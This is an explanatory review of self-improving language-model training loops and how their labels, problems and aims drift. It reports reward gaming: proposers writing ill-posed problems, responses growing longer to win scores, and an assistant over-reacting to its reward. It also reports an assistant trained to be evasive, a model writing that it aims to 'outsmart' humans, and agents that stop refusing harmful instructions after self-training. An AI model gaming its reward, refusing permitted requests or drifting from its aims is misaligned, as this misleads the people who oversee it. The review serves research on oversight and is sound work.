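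Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on standard programming and mathematics problems. The average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model with about 7 billion parameters, rose from 40.2% to 50.4%. That was 1.8 points above the best earlier model of its size in their comparison, which had trained on problems people had collected. The 3- and 14-billion-parameter versions gained 5.7 and 13.2 points. On problems like those in training, the smallest model seemed to level off after about 200 updates, while the larger two kept improving.

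Learning to propose better problems contributed surprisingly little. Zhao and colleagues' general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model scored 39.8% before training, 45.4% when they trained only the solver, and 46.8% when they trained both the proposer and the solver. Training the solver alone therefore produced about 80% of the gain. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) describes a loop that never trains its problem generator, although its answers come from the solver rather than from Python.

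The interpreter checks answers, not the reasoning that leads to them. A Llama model trained this way wrote in one solution that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that such loops still need human oversight.

### Problems labelled by a vote

R-Zero works without an interpreter. In each round, the proposer trains for 5 updates and then writes 8,000 mathematics problems. The solver answers each problem ten times, and the program keeps those for which the most common answer appears three to seven times. The solver then trains on these problems for 15 updates, using the most common answers as labels.

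This table shows the average mathematics scores of three Qwen3 models over four rounds:

| Parameters | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

Most of the gain came in the first round, and all three models later got worse, though the larger ones took longer to start declining. The paper gives two figures for the 4-billion-parameter model's third-round score, 49.12 and 49.93. An 8-billion-parameter model gained about 5 points in three rounds, and two Llama-derived OctoThinker models gained 2 to 3 points.

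The problems did become harder. Huang and colleagues tested the first-round solver on problems from later rounds, treating GPT-4o's answers as correct. Its accuracy fell from 59% on first-round problems to 47% on those from the third. But the labels also got worse. The share of labels that matched GPT-4o's answers fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. When Gemini supplied the answers, the share fell from 71% to 49%, and then to 42% in the fourth round. The large disagreement between the two judges suggests that many of the problems were hard to mark or had no clear answer.

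Wrong labels probably weren't the only reason for the decline. The smallest model started to get worse after a round in which 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving with 49% correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that the models also lost variety or reinforced their own biases.

Using one model for both roles worsened the results. The model's score peaked at 47.3 after the first round and fell to 43.9 by the fourth. Only 63% of its first-round labels were correct, compared with 71% for separate models. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model may be overconfident about problems it wrote itself.

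Crescent, introduced in *The Self-Improvement Paradox* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025), is a simpler loop that also relies on the model alone. It prompts a model to write questions, discards those that are too similar, has the model answer the rest by majority vote, and trains the model on the results. Sun and colleagues report that this improves mathematical reasoning while preserving general ability, and that the same data can also improve weaker models. Crescent has no proposer that could learn to exploit its reward, but its majority-vote labels have the same weakness as R-Zero's.

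### How the problems drift

In these loops, the training problems can drift as well as the answers. The proposer changes what the solver practises on, and rewards can stay high even as the problems become less useful.

The proposer can become repetitive. If a certain kind of geometry problem reliably splits the solver's answers, the proposer can get more reward by writing variations on it than by exploring other topics. R-Zero groups similarly worded problems and subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward for every problem in that group, so 32 similar problems in a batch of 128 lose 0.25 each. Without this penalty, the 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics score fell from 49.1 to 45.8. But the penalty only compares wording within a batch, so it may miss the same idea in different words, and it doesn't stop a problem from coming back in the next batch.

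A problem can also be ill-posed. If a question gives a train's departure time and asks when it arrives, but leaves out the distance, the solver has to guess. Its answers may then split as they would on a well-posed problem of moderate difficulty, so the proposer gets the same reward.

Ill-posed problems can become the majority of accepted problems even if the proposer doesn't write more of them. Suppose 5% of its problems are ill-posed and always pass the three-to-seven filter. At first, 40% of the sound problems also pass, so 5 out of every 43 accepted problems are ill-posed, or 12%. Later, the solver finds most sound problems easy and only 5% of them pass, so just over half of the accepted problems are ill-posed. The proposer can prevent this by learning to write harder sound problems, but learning to write confusing ones may be easier.

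The filter still helps overall because it removes problems on which the answers hardly agree. R-Zero scored 31.2 on general reasoning tests with the filter and 26.7 without it, almost the same as the untrained model's 26.3.

Other problems look hard only because their labels are wrong. If six of the solver's ten answers to 17 × 24 are 398 and the other four are 408, the vote wrongly labels 398 as correct and the proposer gets a reward of 0.8. This reward makes such mistakes more common because it is higher for problems with close votes, where the majority is usually least reliable.

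*Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a reward for problems on which several versions of the solver disagree. Their disagreement may reveal difficulty that a single solver's votes would miss, but it can also result from an ill-posed question.

The solver's own score doesn't reliably show whether any of this is happening. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) reports that, in a related loop, the solver's accuracy dropped sharply each time the proposer supplied new problems. A falling score can mean that the problems are harder, that the problems are worse, or that the solver is worse. A developer needs a fixed set of problems with known answers to tell which.

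### Documents that only the proposer sees

Liu and colleagues identify two weaknesses in loops like R-Zero. Errors in the questions and answers build up as the model trains on them, and the proposer has no information that the solver lacks. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), likewise finds that such loops tend to recycle concepts the solver has already learned.

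The SPICE system gives the proposer a passage from one of 20,000 documents. The proposer writes a question and takes the answer from the passage, and the solver has to answer without seeing the passage. The same model plays both roles, so the only difference in what they know comes from the document.

In one example, the passage gives the diameters of the Sun and the Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the proposer generated a question asking for the Moon's diameter. Later, it generated a problem about an alien moon the size of ours that exactly covers a star as wide as the Sun. The problem gave the moon's distance from the planet, and the solver had to use similar triangles to find the star's distance, but the answer was still a figure from the passage.

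This table shows average scores on mathematics and general reasoning tests, all from Liu and colleagues' own runs:

| Base model | Before training | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 32.4 |

To check that both roles were improving, Liu and colleagues tested later versions of each against a fixed version of the other from update 200. The fixed solver's success rate fell from 55% to 35% as the proposer advanced, while later solvers' success rate on the fixed proposer's problems rose from 55% to 85%. They report steady improvement over the 640 updates, with no decline like R-Zero's.

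The documents explain only part of SPICE's lead. On Qwen3-4B, the loop scored 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them. Changing only the proposer's reward had about as large an effect in a separate comparison, where SPICE scored 44.9 with its own reward, 43.6 with R-Zero's and 40.7 with Absolute Zero's. This supports aiming for problems that the solver gets right about half the time, at least when the answers come from documents.

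A document also doesn't guarantee a correct label. SPICE accepts any question in the right format without checking that the passage supports the answer, so if the proposer misreads the passage, the label will be wrong. The document may also be wrong. But these errors don't depend on the solver's own answers, so they are less likely to reinforce its mistakes than labels chosen by a vote among those answers.

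*Dr. Zero* (2026) uses a similar idea to train models that search for information. Its proposer and solver start from the same model and use no human-written questions or answers, but they rely on an external search system. Both loops therefore take in external information.

### How much correct answers add

So much can go wrong with the problems that it is hard to tell how much these loops lose by labelling their own answers. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) isolates this loss by giving the model sound problems and withholding only the answers. It uses puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For example, Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that they are both knights. The only consistent answer is that Ann is a knight and Bob is a knave.

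Qi and colleagues use a program to generate puzzles together with their solutions, so no human experts are involved. A model writes several solutions to each puzzle and judges each one repeatedly. It then trains to prefer solutions it usually accepts over those it usually rejects. For comparison, they train the same model with exact answers in place of its judgements.

They trained Gemma 3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from Google, on puzzles with two to five people and tested it on puzzles with up to eight. It scored 31.0% before training. Afterwards, it scored:

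| Training puzzles | Own judgements | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three people | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| Two or three people, then four or five | 44.8% | 53.3% |

The model reached 42.2% when it revised its solutions after feedback, and 44.1% with three rounds on the easier puzzles. Qi and colleagues put the overall gap at 8 to 13 points, but they compare every method with the best result from correct answers, which took two stages of training. With one stage of training for each, the gap was about 6 points.

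The gap between training on a model's own judgements and training on correct answers narrowed in larger models. With revision, the 12-billion-parameter version rose from 47.5% to 52.8%, about 87% of the gain from training on correct answers, which raised it to 53.6%. The 1-billion-parameter version gained at most 0.6 points from its own judgements, compared with 4.7 from correct answers. Revision didn't help it, partly because it often turned correct solutions into wrong ones.

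Training on self-generated labels may work best as preparation for training on correct answers. When the 4-billion-parameter model used its own judgements on the easy puzzles and correct answers on the harder ones, it reached 53.3%, the same as with correct answers throughout. Similarly, Huang and colleagues found that their 4-billion-parameter model scored 2.35 points higher when it went through the R-Zero loop before training on human-labelled problems than when it trained on those problems alone.

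These puzzles are unusually easy to mark. When Qi and colleagues instead used mathematics and science problems that included proofs and open-ended questions, the 4-billion-parameter model gained only 1.6 points on a standard mathematics test. They suspect the model couldn't reliably tell sound solutions from plausible but flawed ones, though they couldn't separate this from the effect of changing the type of problem.

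### New tasks from earlier attempts

A loop can also expand its set of tasks without writing new problems. In *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement*, Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach (2026) train models to improve their own earlier attempts, using a method called Exploratory Iteration (ExIt). This method is different from expert iteration, which is also usually abbreviated to ExIt.

Suppose a model's first attempt at 17 × 24 correctly splits the problem into 17 × 20 and 17 × 4 but gets the second product wrong. Exploratory Iteration can save this attempt and make "improve this solution" a new task. If the next attempt is better but still wrong, improving that one can become another task. The method picks the attempts that are most informative for training, and the model trains on one revision at a time.

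Jiang and colleagues tested this on competition mathematics, the use of software tools, and machine-learning engineering. The trained models could keep improving their answers to new problems for more steps than they had typically taken in training. This worked even when training started from a single problem.

This approach avoids some of the dangers of a free proposer. The underlying problem doesn't change, so it stays well-posed if it was at the start, and any checker that can mark the first attempt can also mark a revision. But the new tasks stay close to the original ones, so the method can't introduce a topic that the originals don't cover.

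### The comparison with games

Self-play in Go also produces its own problems, since each move gives the opponent a new position to solve. The rules determine which positions are valid as well as who has won, so a player can make the game harder for its opponent only by playing better, not by creating a nonsensical position.

AlphaGo Zero played against itself, and equally strong players each win about half their games, so it needed no separate reward for finding problems of medium difficulty. Training a language model to propose problems with a 50% success rate is meant to recreate this balance, but a confusing question can produce the same rate as a good one.

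Absolute Zero comes closest to a game, because Python determines which programs run and what they output. A proof checker can play the same role in mathematics. Zhao and colleagues describe an earlier system, Minimo, in which one agent proposes mathematical statements and another tries to prove them. But neither Python nor a proof checker checks whether a problem is worth solving. A program can be hard to follow only because it contains many pointless calculations, and a theorem can be true but trivial. AlphaGo Zero practised the game its developers wanted it to win, whereas a model that writes its own problems has to practise on one set of problems to get better at another.

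## Loops guided by written principles and self-scoring

Developers who want to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless need a way to score responses that code can't check. They can use Python to check a program's output, but not to check whether a reply to a grieving user was kind or whether advice on a business plan was honest.

Drift is more serious in these tasks because it can change a model's aims as well as its accuracy. If a model gets worse at multiplication, anyone with a calculator can tell. But suppose a model that reviews business plans becomes slightly more encouraging in every round. If the same model also judges the reviews, its standard for a helpful review may shift too, and flattering reviews will then score highly.

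### Critique and revision

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic wrote a short list of principles, which they called a constitution, and trained an assistant to be harmless by having a model apply them. They did not ask people to label harmful responses.

They started with a model that human ratings had trained only to be helpful, so it usually complied with harmful requests. The first stage works like this:

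1. The model answers a request that is meant to provoke a harmful response, such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi. It recommends a hacking app.
2. The program picks one of 16 principles at random and asks the model to criticise its answer. The model writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. The model rewrites its answer and now advises against hacking.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3, often with a different principle, until there are four revisions.
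5. A pretrained model trains on the revisions, together with ordinary helpful answers.

The improvement step is critique and revision, and the last step is distillation. Bai and colleagues used 182,831 harmful prompts, and a model had written more than three-quarters of them.

A scoring model trained on human ratings scored each revision as more harmless but less helpful than the one before. The first revision removed most of the harm. The critiques often contained inaccurate or exaggerated complaints, and large models did almost as well when they revised without a critique. The instruction to remove harmful content may therefore matter more than the model's reasoning about what was wrong.

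### Turning principles into a reward

In the second stage, the model from the first stage writes two responses to each harmful prompt, and a feedback model compares them. The program shows the feedback model both responses and a principle, such as one that asks which response a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. If p(A) and p(B) are the probabilities that the feedback model gives to answering "A" and "B", the label for response A is

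p(A) / [p(A) + p(B)].

For example, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 give a label of 75%. A preference model learns to predict these labels, and reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to write responses that the preference model scores highly. The preference model also learned from 135,296 comparisons in which people judged helpfulness directly.

Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant as more harmless than one trained on human labels for harm. Part of its advantage came from a flaw in those labels. Earlier crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", so the assistant trained on their labels learned to be evasive. For the new comparison, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer a refusal with an explanation when two responses were equally harmless, so the older assistant was judged by a different standard from the one it was trained on.

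The new assistant could also exploit its reward if trained too long. It became overly harsh and told many users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for", whatever they had asked. Bai and colleagues rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. They also tried having the feedback model reason before it chose, but this produced labels close to 0% or 100%, and the assistant learned to give more extreme responses. Limiting the labels to between 40% and 60% worked better.

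### What the principles fix

People write the principles, but a model interprets them in each case. A principle of choosing the less harmful response doesn't specify whether a frank account of a drug's effects is harmful, so two models could apply it and choose different responses.

A model with parameters θ gives a response y the score s_θ(y, c) by applying a principle c. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, the preference model is separate from the assistant, so c and θ stay fixed while the assistant trains. The reward is therefore an external objective, even though it comes from a model's interpretation of the principle.

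Bai and colleagues ran the procedure only once. They suggested repeating it with new feedback to keep the preference model up to date with the kinds of responses the assistant was writing. If the latest assistant also supplied that feedback, the score in round t would be s_θt(y, c). By round 50, the model might apply the same written principle differently than it did in round 1, for example by treating any discussion of drugs as harmful.

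### Self-rewarding language models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model both to write responses and to score them. They started with Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score a response. The model had helped write the scoring examples, but the researchers kept only those that agreed with human rankings.

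In each round, a separate, fixed model writes new prompts. The current model writes four responses to each prompt and scores each response three times on a scale from 0 to 5, with points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The program pairs the responses with the highest and lowest average scores, and the model trains to prefer the higher-scoring one.

This training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one without training a separate reward model. The next table shows the results. The agreement column shows how often the model ranked two responses in the same order as people did, and the win rates are based on GPT-4's judgements.

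| Stage | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with people | Average response length | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the starting examples | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 | 60.3% |
| After one self-rewarding round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 | 59.3% |
| After two self-rewarding rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 | 57.7% |

The model became a slightly better judge without any new scoring examples. Yuan and colleagues think this happened because judging also involves following instructions, which the model was learning to do better.

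The responses more than doubled in length, though, and judges tend to rate longer responses more highly. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of the gain. They also compared responses themselves on 50 prompts, without knowing which model wrote each one, and found similar progress. This is useful support, but people may also prefer longer responses.

The loop also relied partly on another company's model, Claude 2, which compared versions of the model being trained to help decide when to stop. Yuan and colleagues ran no safety tests, and the scoring instructions included nothing about honesty or harm, so the results don't show whether the model's aims changed.

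### A score hidden in the model

In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) get scores without asking the model for a verdict. Their method, DICE, starts from a model that has already been through DPO and compares it with the model from before that training. The implicit reward is

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where π is the newer model, π_ref is the older one, and β is a setting from DPO. Suppose preference training made one response eight times as probable and another half as probable. With β = 0.1, their rewards are 0.21 and −0.07.

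DICE samples 16 responses to each prompt, pairs the ones with the highest and lowest rewards, and runs DPO again. In the next round, the newest model becomes π and the one before it becomes π_ref.

The reward therefore measures what the last round of training changed, and a next round that followed it exactly would make the same change again. Suppose a model was equally likely to give a long or a short answer, and the original preference training made the long one twice as likely as the short one. The ratio would then go from 2:1 to 4:1 and 8:1 over the next two rounds, although nobody had asked for long answers to become even more common.

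Chen and colleagues found a strong bias towards length. The preferred responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. They penalized responses for each character and set the penalty so that this average difference was close to zero. In one round without any older data, this raised the length-adjusted win rate of Zephyr-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, from 13.3% to 18.9%. Doubling the penalty made the responses less than half as long and lowered the win rate to 14.4%.

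This table compares DICE with asking the model to score its own responses, using the same length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo:

| Model and source of scores | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, implicit reward | 12.7% | 19.0% | 20.7% |
| Zephyr-7B, written verdict | 12.7% | 15.4% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, implicit reward | 18.2% | 25.1% | 27.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, written verdict | 18.2% | 20.3% | 21.8% |

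Chen and colleagues worried that a model trained only on its own scores might keep reinforcing its current judgments and forget what it had learned from the original preferences, so they mixed those preferences back into the training data, a technique called experience replay. In tests on Zephyr-7B over two rounds, an equal mixture worked best. Training only on the old preferences did much worse, with the win rate falling to 4.6% after two rounds.

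Chen and colleagues describe the old data as human preferences, but it comes from UltraFeedback, a collection that GPT-4 labelled. Either way, the labels stay the same when the model changes, so they limit how far the model's own scores can lead it. Even with replay, Chen and colleagues saw no further steady gains beyond three rounds.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for a whole set of labels that fit together. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), gives a set of labelled examples D the score

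U(D) = α Σ log P(y_i | x_i, all the other labelled examples) − I(D).

Here y_i is the label for example x_i, and P is the probability that a pretrained model gives that label after seeing the other labeled examples. I(D) counts logical contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Without the second term, giving every example the same label could earn a high score, because each label would be easy to predict.

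Wen and colleagues illustrate this with claims such as "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests", along with the reverse of each. A claim and its reverse can't both be true. Marking both quoted claims as true fits a single idea of harmlessness, but marking both as false is equally consistent, with the meaning of "harmless" reversed. The model favors the first labeling only because of its existing concept of "harmless".

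The search starts with eight random labels. At each step it labels one example, resolves any contradictions and keeps the change if U rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers U, especially early on, so that it doesn't get stuck with a poor set of labels. Even when all eight starting labels were wrong, the final accuracy fell only moderately.

Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama models on the labels:

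| Task | ICM labels | Comparison labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematics solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct answers) |
| Is this claim true? | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct answers) |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |

In the last result, one person had labelled each training example, while the test used the majority view of four people. ICM therefore beat single, fairly noisy human judgements at predicting a more careful human judgement, which doesn't mean that the model understood helpfulness better than people do.

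Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a chat assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. They used a variant of the method to label which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used it to train the assistant with reinforcement learning. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's own high-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. However, the grader was another Anthropic reward model, so the test measured agreement with the company's existing standards. They also didn't repeat the process with the trained assistant as the new source of labels, so the experiment provides little evidence about drift.

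ICM can't find an arbitrary preference that the model hasn't been told about. Wen and colleagues imagined someone who likes any poem that mentions the sun, but asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than chance at picking the poem that person would prefer. A short written principle could have stated this preference, and Wen and colleagues suggest using ICM to judge which response follows a constitution more closely.

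### Do habits grow when a model trains on itself?

Theory gives some reason to expect that self-improving loops need an external objective. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), Ren and colleagues (2024) prove that repeated self-training strengthens a model's prior biases if the model learns from examples roughly as a Bayesian reasoner would. The loop would then eventually reflect the model's built-in tendencies, regardless of what it had learned just before the loop began.

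Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested this with seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and contempt for humanity. They gave a model one of the traits by training it on a few examples, then trained each new model on the previous one's outputs. GPT-4o-mini rated the strength of the trait and the coherence of the text from 1 to 100. If s(M_j) is the trait score after cycle j, they counted the trait as amplified when

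s(M_j) − s(M_seed) ≥ 15

for some cycle from the fourth onwards, where M_seed is the model that first received the trait. The threshold keeps random variation in the ratings from counting as drift, but a lasting rise of 14 points wouldn't count either.

In ordinary supervised training, each cycle restarted from the original model, and most traits stayed level or faded. With enough data, a trait could last for at least 20 cycles without growing. Amplification was rare and sensitive to small changes. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model trained on 24 examples, but with 26 it almost disappeared by the sixth cycle. When models trained on free-form documents, only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification. The text usually became less coherent in such cases, and one model ended up writing mostly lucky emojis.

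The results were different with DPO. Roe and colleagues treated the latest model's responses as preferred and the original model's as rejected, to imitate users who always prefer the newest version. Traits reliably grew, in some runs to an extreme, when each cycle continued from the previous model, but mostly didn't grow when each cycle restarted from the original model.

Self-rewarding models and DICE also continue from the previous round's parameters. But they choose between two responses from the same model, so neither method inherently favors newer outputs. The experiment therefore doesn't show that they would amplify traits in the same way. It does suggest that restarting from the original model, as Zelikman and colleagues did in STaR, may limit drift as well as overfitting.

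### Changes that the reward does not measure

A model's behaviour can also change in ways unrelated to its reward. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested the safety of models trained with Absolute Zero, the loop in which a model writes its own programming problems and its answers are checked with Python. Every model they tested gave safe responses less often after self-training. Safety declined gradually in two 7-billion-parameter models that they tested every 10 steps over 200 steps of the loop. In a separate loop, an agent that operates a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

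The Python checks were accurate but only covered programming, and a correct reward for one task does nothing to preserve behaviour that the task doesn't involve.

It is less clear that self-generated data caused the decline. *SEABench* (2026) points out that comparing a model before and after such a process doesn't show which part of the process was responsible, and cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened safety. A better comparison would be with the same model trained for equally long on programming problems written by people.

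Traits can even spread through data that seems unrelated to them, an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025), in which a model told to be obsessed with cats wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers sometimes came to favour cats too. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces this to a direction in the first model's internal activity. Removing that direction from the training data prevented the transfer.

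Filtering the text may not help. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), the first model paraphrased ordinary sentences instead of writing numbers. The second model's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the sentences were unrelated to that preference, and by 18.1 points when they contradicted it. The evidence is strongest when both models start from the same base model, as they do in a self-improving loop. But most of it concerns harmless preferences, and the title of "Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact" attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added parameters, so full training may behave differently.

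These experiments also show why drift is hard to measure. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tabulates how much each trait in the first model changes every trait in the second. The effect on a different trait can be larger than the effect on the same one. A developer who tested only for flattery could therefore miss the largest change.

### Can a model preserve its own aims?

The argument for trusting the loop is that a model with good values will also apply them when it judges responses. If it values honesty, it will give dishonest responses low scores, so few of them will be among the preferred examples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that, since their model became a better judge, later versions might catch safety problems that earlier ones missed. Some traits also lasted 20 cycles in Roe and colleagues' experiments, which shows that training on a model's own outputs doesn't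 necessarily weaken a disposition.

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) offers some further support. Models repeatedly rewrote their own prompts in 54 runs, and certain values stayed stable throughout. But their parameters never changed, so the same underlying model wrote every version. The study also shows that the choice of measure matters. All the models behaved safely, but the Claude models treated safety as an operating rule and didn't list it among their values, so a count of stated values would have missed it.

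The argument against self-scoring is that the judge applies its current aims. If training makes a model slightly less honest, it will tolerate slightly more dishonesty when it judges the next round, and no step in the loop compares it with the original model.

As in iterated amplification, the total error levels off only if something, such as a fixed standard, removes part of it in each round. Suppose nothing does, and each round shifts the model's aims by 1 unit. After 100 rounds, its aims will be 100 units from where they started if every shift is in the same direction, or typically about 10 units if the shifts are random and partly cancel.

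A more accurate judge can make each error smaller, which may be enough in a short loop. If it reduced each error from one unit to a tenth of a unit, the model would be 10 units from its original aims after 100 rounds instead of 100. But the distance would still grow, because a judge that changes with the model can't return the model to its original aims once both have drifted from them.

Developers can add a fixed standard by keeping the original model as a judge, replaying old preferences or running the same safety tests after every round. *SAHOO* (2026) proposes monitoring changes in a model's vocabulary and in how it organises its responses, and adding a penalty for breaking safety constraints. However, a shift in vocabulary may be harmless, and a model can adopt worse aims without changing its style. A frozen copy of the original model also keeps whatever misunderstandings it had at the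 start, so Wen and colleagues would still have people check that a model interprets its constitution as intended. If the judge changes from round to round, people would have to repeat that check, because the next version may interpret the same words differently.
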